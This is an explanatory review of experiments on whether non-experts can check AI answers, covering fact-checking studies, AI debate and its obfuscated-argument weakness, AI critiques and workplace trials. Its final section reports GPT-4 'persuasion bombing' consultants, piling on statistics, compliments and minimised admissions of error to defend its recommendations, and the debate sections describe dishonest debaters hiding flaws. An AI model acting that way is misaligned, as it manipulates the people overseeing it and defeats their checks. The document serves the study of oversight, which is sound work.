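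Recchia and colleagues measured both how well people reasoned and how well they judged a model's answers in subjects that few of them knew, so the experiment is unusually direct evidence on whether general critical thinking is enough. If it were, the best reasoners should have been clearly more accurate.

People who scored higher on numeracy or on judging the short arguments were only slightly more accurate. The correlation with accuracy was 0.25 for numeracy and 0.15 for judging arguments. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average in numeracy would be at about the 60th percentile for accuracy, and someone equally good at judging arguments would be at about the 56th. Scores on the trick questions and the block puzzle did not correlate significantly with accuracy. None of the tests predicted the results in statistical models that accounted for other factors,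 although some of the fuller models did not fit the data properly.

The real link may be stronger than the measured one. Each person answered only four questions, and someone who is right 71% of the time in the long run would still get two or fewer right about a third of the time. This chance variation makes any correlation look weaker, as does the fact that some of the reasoning tests were very short.

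The correlation could also have little to do with catching errors. Anyone who accepted all of the model's direct answers scored 75%, above the average. Numerate people may have scored well partly because they understood what "right most of the time" implied and overruled the model less. To test this, researchers would have to correlate reasoning scores with the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately, using many more questions per person.

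Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a stronger link using puzzles that need no special knowledge. In their first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles on which the obvious answer is wrong. About two-thirds of them could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on others. People without the assistant got 46% right. People with it got 71% right on puzzles where it was set to be correct and 32% on the others, counting puzzles on which they chose not to consult it. Having the assistant also raised people's confidence by about 12 percentage points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

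People who scored one standard deviation above average on a short intelligence test had about twice the odds of solving a puzzle when the assistant was wrong. So did people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. But these people consulted the assistant less often, and when they did, they were not reliably better at rejecting its bad advice. People who trusted AI more did worse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also lists low need for cognition as one cause of over-reliance, but adds that limited time and attention can lead anyone to accept an answer without checking it.

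Overall, people who consulted the assistant rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. The rate at which they corrected wrong answers was at most 2.8 times the rate at which they rejected right ones, since someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. At that ratio, reviewing the assistant's answers is better than accepting them all only if the assistant is right less than about 73% of the time.

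These puzzles were close to ideal for general reasoning. A person who could solve one could see the assistant's mistake without looking anything up, whereas seeing the problem with the forklift clause would require legal knowledge. It doesn't follow that the same people would notice an invalid term in a contract.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who are more inclined to think critically are better at checking a model. Scores on Lau and colleagues' questionnaire about critical thinking accounted for only 6% of the differences in how accurately 191 people fact-checked a chatbot. The link was clearest when the chatbot gave no useful source, which suggests that high scorers looked for one themselves. However, people filled in the questionnaire after the task, so checking the statements might have affected how they described themselves. In an earlier study, Lau and colleagues found no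 link between the questionnaire and scores on puzzles like Shaw and Nave's, so people who say they think critically about AI may not be the ones who reason best.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged whether AI-written plans and drafts contained errors. Contrary to what advocates of critical thinking would expect, those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider other views and change one's mind, were less accurate, with an odds ratio of 0.72 (1 would mean no link). The accuracy measure counted both missed errors and false alarms, so they may have been too willing to accept faulty drafts or too ready to doubt sound ones. A single correlation is weak evidence, but it suggests that open-mindedness can sometimes make reviewers less accurate.

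### Twenty minutes of research

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave participants more than the earlier seven minutes and let them use outside sources. They paid 106 freelancers, most with university degrees, to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI help. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

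Half of the participants also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. For one question, participants had to choose which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 wrote that one sentence used a word for crying and the other a word for screaming, and suggested looking up both words. This sensible, general advice splits a question that few people could answer into smaller ones they could answer with a dictionary.

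People with the suggestions got 73% right and people without them got 74%. Neither group beat the model, despite about 16 hours of research per person. Specialists who reviewed the suggestions thought only about 40% would help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have helped. A later group, who earned $15 for each right answer, also did no better than the model.

The research also made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when the model was wrong, so they were picking up some useful information, but not enough to change their minds. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People who found support for any part of the model's explanation may have taken it as support for the conclusion. A manager checking the forklift clause could make the same mistake by confirming that hire contracts often limit liability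 and then trusting the whole clause more.

Researching a wrong answer should, on average, reduce an ideal reasoner's confidence in it. Confidence increased instead, so something went wrong, but bias may not be the only cause. GPT-4 learned from text on the web, and where that text was misleading, the same pages could have misled people who searched the web.

Asking people for their own estimate first did not prevent the problem, perhaps because those estimates were close to guesses and people had little reason to defend them. Recchia and colleagues add that hiding the model's answer may not help if reviewers can guess it. For example, people who test whether a model is safe may expect from the start that a competent model will pass.

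Automation bias would produce much the same results, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations. In the version published at AAAI, an AI conference, Recchia and colleagues (2026) also caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

### Ten people without AI

Recchia and colleagues also gave the 48 questions to ten people who could search the web but never saw the model's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw them. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Two others scored only 50% and 58%.

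Luck is unlikely to explain this spread. The ten scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, but it would have been about 6 if everyone had the same 73% chance of getting each question right. Among people who saw GPT-4's answers without research suggestions, the standard deviation was 4 points. Seeing the same answers seems to have made people's scores more similar, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones.

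At least two people could therefore use ordinary web research to answer specialist questions much better than GPT-4. This is some evidence that a capable generalist can check an AI's work, but the group was tiny, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. They also do not report how well the two people reasoned or whether they had studied law or medicine.

Professional experience didn't predict accuracy in the main experiment either. This is only weak evidence against the importance of subject knowledge, because few participants had worked in law or medicine. The analysis also tested for an advantage across all 48 questions, while a nurse, for example, would expect one only on the surgery questions.

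Recchia and colleagues tried to teach the two best researchers' methods to a newer model, GPT-4o, by training it on 72 records of how they had worked. The trained model imitated their research, but its notes did not help GPT-4o answer more accurately than it did when asked directly, so the researchers' skill at checking was not easy to copy from records of their searches.

### Fact-checking where the model is unsure

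Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. But when people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone. If this is right, researchers might make better use of non-experts by finding the questions on which non-experts still have an advantage over the AI.

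In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, using web searches. They had selected the workers for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker that also searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

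The AI fact-checker checked each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where at most 62% of the verdicts agreed, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

Repeated answers from copies of one model can therefore be useful if the copies sometimes disagree, since their disagreement showed where human judgement was most likely to help. Under the break-even condition, a reviewer of all 1,918 verdicts would need to correct wrong verdicts at more than seven times the rate at which they spoil right ones. For the 280 uncertain verdicts, the required ratio falls to about 1.5. A manager could try something similar by asking a model the same legal question in several new conversations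 and looking up the points where its answers differ. This would not reveal mistakes that the model makes every time.

Jain and colleagues then tested different kinds of help for workers judging the uncertain sentences. Showing them only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages worked best. Individual workers' accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not fall on those it had misjudged. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made workers significantly less accurate when it was wrong. With the quotations, workers raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

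The workers also improved with practice. Those working without help got 75.1% of all the sentences right in the first round and 82.7% in a later round drawn from the same pool. The sentences covered many topics, so the workers seem to have become better at checking facts in general, although weaker workers may also have dropped out. By the later round, the quotations no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than people working alone.

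This is the most favourable result for non-experts, because people chosen for general ability improved on a system that outperformed them overall. But the researchers treated other human raters' answers as correct, so the experiment could not count errors that both groups missed.

The task was also narrower than most oversight, because the workers checked only one sentence at a time. The sentence about injuries in the forklift clause contains no fact to look up, and the legal rule it depends on is not in the text. Asking the model to list the legal rules each sentence depends on would turn some knowledge-dependent errors into claims a non-expert could check, but the model might leave out the rule it had overlooked.

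## Experiments in which AI systems argue before a non-expert judge

In a debate, a second AI system raises the objections that a person questioning a single model would have to think of alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train systems whose answers are too hard for people to judge directly.

Two AI systems receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. During training, the judge's verdicts serve as rewards. If training works, people can later ask a system for an answer without holding a debate.

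Irving and colleagues' proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A challenger needs to find only one flaw, even in an argument with many parts. They say experiments are needed to tell whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

One of their examples, counting primes, shows how a judge can settle a question without being able to answer it. Suppose one system, the claimant, says there are 26 primes up to 100, and the other, the challenger, says there are 25. The claimant has to split its total, and gives 15 primes from 1 to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The judge checks that these add up to 26. If the total is wrong, at least one of the parts must be wrong, and the challenger disputes the second. The claimant splits that range, the challenger disputes one half, and after six splits they disagree only about whether 91 is prime. The challenger points out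 that 7 × 13 = 91, which the judge can check in seconds. For primes up to a million, about 20 splits would be enough.

The judge needed only simple arithmetic because the challenger knew where to look. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Without a challenger, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

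A debate about the forklift clause might narrow in a similar way. One system approves the draft. The other objects that the sentence about injuries has no effect under the governing law. The first replies that this rule protects only consumers, and the second quotes a line of the statute that extends it to contracts between businesses. The manager can look up that line and decide the last point with general reasoning, but the debate reached that point only because the second system knew the law.

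### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate fails when a dishonest debater can easily make a false argument whose fatal error is very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that dishonest debaters could often do this in tests with human debaters and judges. They call these obfuscated arguments, and they had no solution to the problem.

A quick test can show that a number is not prime even when its two prime factors are too large for any computer to find in practice. In a debate about such a number, the claimant says that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The challenger knows from the quick test that at least one range does contain a factor, but not which one, and will probably dispute a range in which the claimant is right. Here the challenger might persuade the judge to accept the quick test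 instead, but a dispute in medicine or law may have no such shortcut.

Writing out the whole argument in steps that a person can check would expose its flaw. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible because the version for people can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the version for AI systems is short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way around the problem. The challenger, now called the estimator, only has to give the probability that each smaller claim is true, rather than find the flaw. The claimant, or prover, then picks one claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and a person judges the last and smallest one. The prover is rewarded only for being right about the direction of the estimator's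 error.

In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% probability. If one is false and the prover cannot tell which, the prover will probably pick a true one, and the estimate will be only ten percentage points too low. If the prover divides that range into ten and still cannot find a factor, the next estimate will be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it cannot find.

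The drawback is that, to miss fewer errors, this method also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing, where ρ is a modest number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug favour it. Reversing the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4, and a 5% chance of error in each study gives at most a 20% chance of a reversal. But if a conclusion depends on 100 separate steps all being true, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to overturn it.

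Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this mathematically, and a July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem. The proof assumes that the person judges the final small claim correctly, which experiments would need to test.

### Judges who could not see the text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments with human judges, which mostly used questions about short stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI models also helped in this setting, and that judges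 became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

These judges lacked information rather than expertise. Anyone who can follow a story can understand a quotation from it, so an honest debater could settle a dispute by quoting the right line. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in Michael's consultancies arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. Quoting a statute may not settle a dispute in the same way, because the manager may not know how courts interpret it.

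### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues came closer to testing a gap in subject knowledge. They chose ten topics that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Participants picked the statement they thought was true from a pair, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and participants were not allowed to look anything up. In one case, they had to decide whether the US government in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights, or had funded research and decided they were not viable.

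The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. In the basic debate experiment, 92 people were right 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

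The starting accuracy of 41.3% was below the 50% expected from guessing because of how Carro and colleagues chose the groups. They first asked people about the topic in general, for example whether anyone had developed supersonic aircraft, and kept roughly equal numbers with right and wrong beliefs. The false statements fitted the wrong general belief, so people who held it usually chose them. In the debate group, 20% of people with the wrong belief started with the right answer, compared with 62% of those with the right belief.

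Only 38 of the 92 people started with the right answer, so the group had a lot of room to improve, and even random changes of mind would have moved it towards 50%. By the end, 57.6% had the right answer, but the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this is not clearly better than guessing. The changes people made are stronger evidence that the debates helped. Nineteen of the 54 who started out wrong switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who started out right switched away from it.

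The gain also depends on the judges' mix of beliefs. If 80% of the judges had held the right general belief, the same results would imply accuracy of 53% before the debates and 65% after, a gain of 12 points instead of 16.

Consultancy led 16 of the 39 people who started with a wrong answer (41%) to the right one, a slightly larger share than debate did (35%). But debate did better overall because it led only 11% of those who started with the right answer to a wrong one, compared with 18 of 41 (44%) for consultancy.

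AI models that answered the questions directly did much better than the human judges. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%, so the judges could have done better by accepting either model's answer. But debate is meant for cases in which nobody can safely trust a model's answer, and questions with well-known answers only simulate this situation.

### Three judges instead of one

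Carro and colleagues also calculated how well judges would have done by voting. They sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% after. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the advantage over a single judge. If three people are each right with probability p and make independent errors, their majority is right with probability

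p²(3 − 2p)

After reading a debate, individuals in these experiments were right about 59% of the time, which gives a majority accuracy of about 63%. Weighting by confidence increased the number of groups that reached the correct answer by a net two out of 72, so it may not be a real improvement.

Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. People who discussed a debate in an online chat for three to ten minutes were right 63.0% of the time before the chat and 62.2% after. Others discussed the debate with two AI models, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. Voting works best when people make different mistakes, and discussion can make their mistakes more alike.

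Judges' confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. After a debate, 74% of judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right, compared with 61% of all judges in the same pool. A firm could act on the confident verdicts and send the other cases to a lawyer, but about a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

### Prior beliefs and persuasive presentation

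People often have strong views on subjects they have never studied. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade masks block less than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in this experiment and Carro's.

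| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues: right general belief | 61.7 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Carro and colleagues: wrong general belief | 20.0 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues: everyone | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

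Mainstream judges finished 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was under five points and could be due to chance. So broadly correct views about the disease did not protect people from a misleading consultant on a specific claim, but an opponent's reply helped. The debaters' sources gave them information the judges lacked, so part of debate's benefit may have come from the same kind of information gap as in the short-story experiments.

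Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read an AI debate about which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. The stories required no specialist knowledge, but the judges were right only about half the time. Changes in how one side presented its case made judges more likely to choose that side, whether or not it was right. Judges were also more accurate when the correct side spoke first. Those who said they were familiar with the bias a debater was exploiting were no better at resisting it.

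The test was hard for the judges because they never saw the original stories, and the innocent suspect was the one earlier readers had most often thought guilty. Liu and colleagues also kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may mislead people less. Still, lack of expertise cannot explain these mistakes, because people had both arguments in front of them and needed only general reasoning.

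### Five non-programmers judging code

Software could be a good subject for debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a dispute over a large change to a program that narrows to which version of a software library is in use. A judge could check that without understanding the rest of the code.

A team at New York University had five people who could not program judge debates about code. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. They could use a search engine but visited less than one web page per session on average. In each of two pilot studies, they judged a total of ten debates and ten consultancies.

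The team then dropped the project in that form. On easy questions, the models could not argue competently for wrong answers. On harder ones, the models made too many mistakes on both sides. Differences in style or formatting could also give away which side was wrong.

Judges did so well with a single consultant that the team considered the setting invalid. The experiment was meant to imitate an AI system that understands code far better than the judge and can exploit that advantage. If a dishonest consultant cannot fool non-programmers, researchers cannot learn whether debate would protect them. The team therefore did not count the result against debate, but the pilots are not evidence for debate either. They also do not show how people would fare against a system that argues well for a wrong answer.

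### When the model backs the answer it believes

In the consultancies so far, researchers told the model which answer to defend. When a manager reviews a model's draft, however, the model has chosen the answer itself. Recchia and colleagues call this open consultancy.

Open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for, is a harder test for the judge. If researchers make a consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees is right 50% of the time, and a judge with even a little discernment will do better. If the model chooses its own answers and is right 90% of the time, the judge has to be right more than 90% of the time to improve on always agreeing. The model's mistakes may also be harder to notice, because it is arguing for the answer it would give anyway.

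In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges finished with the right answer in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. That is a catch rate of 37% and a false alarm rate of 16%, a ratio of 2.3. If the same rates applied to a model that was right 90% of the time, people would be right 79% of the time after reviewing its answers. They would be more accurate than the model only if it were right less than about 70% of the time.

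This calculation assumes that people react to a model's own mistakes as they do to assigned ones. That seems reasonable, because people's catch rate and false alarm rate were close to these in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, which was an open consultancy.

An opponent might help here too, since people in that experiment who had read arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model got wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a format in which one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a weaker AI model judges. According to Carro and colleagues, it found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A capable model debating contract law before the manager would meet that condition, but the experiment does not show that a human judge would benefit.

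After a debate, Rahman's judges were right only 70.1% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time makes 10 errors in every 100 answers. Replacing its answers with the judges' verdicts would raise that to about 30, if the judges were equally accurate whichever side was true.

### Critiques written by AI

In a simpler arrangement, an AI system lists the faults in a piece of work and a person decides which ones are real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites experiments from 2022 and 2024 that found such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and AI-written code. The AI systems also reported problems that did not exist.

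AI critics can now find many errors in technical work. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Different systems tended to find different errors, so together they found 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. The manager has the same difficulty noticing what is missing from a contract. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a combined list from several critics might contain 93 real errors and hundreds of mistaken complaints, which a non-expert would have to tell apart.

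Even people who know the field may rely too heavily on a critique. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a machine-learning paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The 2026 paper raises the possibility that the critique anchored them, pulling their ratings towards its own view. The similar ratings could also be chance, since the trial covered only one paper and four people. If anchoring is the cause, agreement among people who have read the same critique is weak evidence that the critique is right.

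*EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts check AI assessments of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct assessments. At these rates, expert review improves on accepting every assessment only if the AI system is right less than about 81% of the time. The real threshold is probably lower, because the experts often disagreed with a faulty assessment without changing their own rating. Non-experts would presumably find the task harder.

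People also like AI critiques, but that doesn't show they can judge them well. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where authors and reviewers received AI reviews alongside human ones. In 5,834 survey responses, they preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Most respondents knew the field, but the survey measured their opinions, not whether the reviews led to better decisions.

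### How much the judge needs to know

Because a critique can be wrong, and so can a reply to it, Irving and colleagues propose letting the debate continue until the disagreement is simple enough for the judge to settle. They imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Both sides accept that free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether free functors are therefore unique. A judge who doesn't know what these terms mean can still see that the conclusion follows.

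Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, because the judge cannot tell whether the accepted statements are true and relies on a debater to object if they are not. They also point out that much human reasoning uses complex concepts that nobody can reduce to rules of this kind. Whether a limit on liability is "reasonable", for example, depends on how courts have used the word.

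Samuel Bowman sets a higher standard in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He hopes the person will fully understand why an answer is correct, with little need to defer to the model. To meet that standard, debate would have to teach the judge something about the subject. Carro and colleagues ran a modest test of this, in which 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The difference is consistent with their having learned something, but it could also be due to chance.

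The evidence fits the view that debate works mainly by supplying missing knowledge. Carro and colleagues suggest that it helps more when judges lack information than when they have to change an existing belief. Judges improved in the short-story experiments, where debaters could show them the missing evidence. Liu's judges did poorly even though they needed no specialist knowledge. General reasoning is most useful at the end of a debate, when the judge can check a claim against something outside the argument, such as a quotation, a calculation or the text of a law.

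To judge the forklift clause, the manager needs at least one debater that knows the rule about injuries. Carro and Rahman both used two copies of one model as debaters. If the firm did the same with the model that drafted the clause, and that model did not know the rule, neither debater would mention it. The manager might follow the debate, correctly decide who had won, and still sign a clause that does not protect the firm.

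## Trials of people using AI outside their own field

At work, people ask an AI model for a draft or advice, change what they think needs changing, and use the result. They rarely judge a debate or choose between two given answers. Several teams of researchers have graded work produced this way. Their trials are closer to the forklift manager's situation than most oversight experiments, but harder to interpret.

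A poor result shows that the person did not detect or repair the AI's faults, but it doesn't show which step failed. The manager might have left out a fact the model needed, overlooked the sentence about injuries, noticed it without knowing how to fix it, or spoiled a sentence that was right. A good result can mislead too, because the model may have written something that needed no correction. To find out whether people added anything, researchers also have to grade the model's own work (the deference baseline), which only some did.

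### Writing articles at IG

IG, a British online trading company, publishes articles about investing on its website. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether the company's AI tools would let other employees do the work of the web analysts who normally write these articles. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists, who do related work, and 40 technology specialists, mostly software developers and data scientists. Everyone first planned an article, setting out its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers assigned the AI tools at random. They designed the experiment in 2024, so the tools date from then.

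The table gives average scores out of 5, mostly from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

| Group | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 or 3.42 |

The last figure is uncertain because Harvard Business Review gives the technologists 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it, while Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives 3.42 with it. Either way, AI barely changed the quality of their articles. Across all the groups, AI cut the average writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

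Vendraminelli and colleagues explain the results by "knowledge distance", or how far a person's occupation is from the one that normally does the task. AI closed the gap on both tasks for marketing specialists, but only on planning for technologists. The researchers call the point at which AI stops closing the gap the "GenAI wall".

In *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026) report interviews suggesting that many of the technologists' edits made the AI's text worse. In oversight terms, these edits were false alarms about sound work. The technologists treated the article like technical documentation, so they cut it below the best length for search engines and removed lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist, who did not fully understand the AI's suggestions, said "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

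Many other technologists pasted in what the AI suggested, according to Harvard Business Review. Pasting keeps the AI's faults but doesn't add new ones, as bad editing does. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told the workplace publication Charter that people who don't know a field are "just performing at the baseline of the model" and might catch only blatant mistakes. If the edits did as much harm as the interviews suggest, some technologists finished below that baseline. Confirming this would require a grade for the AI's unedited article.

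Candelon and Bojinov think that even novices can evaluate an AI's suggestions for an outline, because outlines follow a template. The planning scores are consistent with general judgement being enough for this task, but the three groups would also have scored about the same if the AI had written good outlines and everyone had kept them.

The marketing specialists are better evidence that a person can judge work without being able to produce it. They had no experience writing these articles, but they worked in the same department as the writers and knew what a good article looked like. Their knowledge is close to the interactional expertise that Collins and Evans described.

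Factors other than knowledge distance could also explain the gap. The articles had to suit IG, and a preference for short, direct writing would not be a fault everywhere. Rand reports that the grades followed a scoring chart from IG's head of research. A page of house rules might have closed much of the gap, although someone who knew marketing would have had to write it. Marketing specialists may also write for customers more often than developers do, so the gap could partly reflect practice at writing. Technologists also had less reason to care about a task so far from their jobs.

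The experiment also had only 12 web analysts, randomly split between two conditions, so each of their averages comes from just a few people. It could easily have missed a real difference between analysts and marketing specialists.

### Medical advice for the public

The participants at IG knew what the company wanted from the article, but a patient may not know which facts matter. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this problem in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

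Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache on a night out. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was often a search engine.

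When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. People often left out symptoms that the model needed. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, about twice as often as people gave one in their final answers, so much of the loss came after people had seen the right answer. The models usually suggested more than one condition, and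 people had to decide which fitted, such as whether chest pain came from a heart attack or a torn aorta.

The model's 94.9% accuracy depended on a doctor having already put the important details into the scenario, so people's failure to trust the model does not explain the whole 60-percentage-point gap. A person who describes their own symptoms badly cannot get that accuracy by accepting the reply. Similarly, an AI model might draft a good clause if a lawyer described the firm's situation, but a poor one if the manager described it and forgot to mention that customers' employees would drive the trucks.

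The participants were also acting out someone else's illness. Real patients can notice new symptoms and have more reason to persist, but they may be frightened or in pain. The trial is strong evidence of how people used these models, but weaker evidence of how well they would check a finished diagnosis.

### Pushing back on an answer

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick, examined what happened when business consultants asked an AI model to justify answers they doubted. The consultants worked for Boston Consulting Group and used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment.

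Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, but Stackpole (2026) reports 244 consultants in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. The smaller figure may cover only the consultants who tried to check the model's answers.

When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and comparisons to support it. If they pressed further, it added apologies, compliments and assurances of effort but kept the same recommendation. Further challenges brought a wider mix of arguments and appeals. Some replies admitted errors but described them as minor. Another apologised for "the confusion" and said the consultant had not supplied any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

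Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says the person ends up persuaded, or worn down enough to accept the output. The conversation logs are less direct evidence of this than of how GPT-4 replied. Walsh does not report how many consultants dropped a sound objection. Measuring how GPT-4's replies affected their judgement would require a comparison group whose model answered challenges neutrally.

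The education technology writer Stephen Downes adds that the model was already old and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If two brands were both reasonable investments, a model that kept defending one of them was not necessarily misleading anybody. Downes also compares GPT-4's replies to how people respond when asked to defend their work.

Still, the study points to a problem that arises even when no one is persuaded. Challenging a model's answer helps a user judge it only if the model keeps its right answers more often than its wrong ones. If it keeps 90% of both, a manager who asks "Are you sure this clause is valid?" learns nothing from a yes. The manager also learns nothing if a sycophantic model gives way whenever a user objects. In both cases, following the ordinary advice to question claims doesn't help the manager judge the clause.

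Questioning sometimes worked better in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where people could cross-examine GPT-3.5 in new conversations that did not include the answer it had already defended. The consultant study likewise recommends checking facts outside the chat. It also suggests asking the model for neutral rather than confident answers and having a separate AI system criticise the output.

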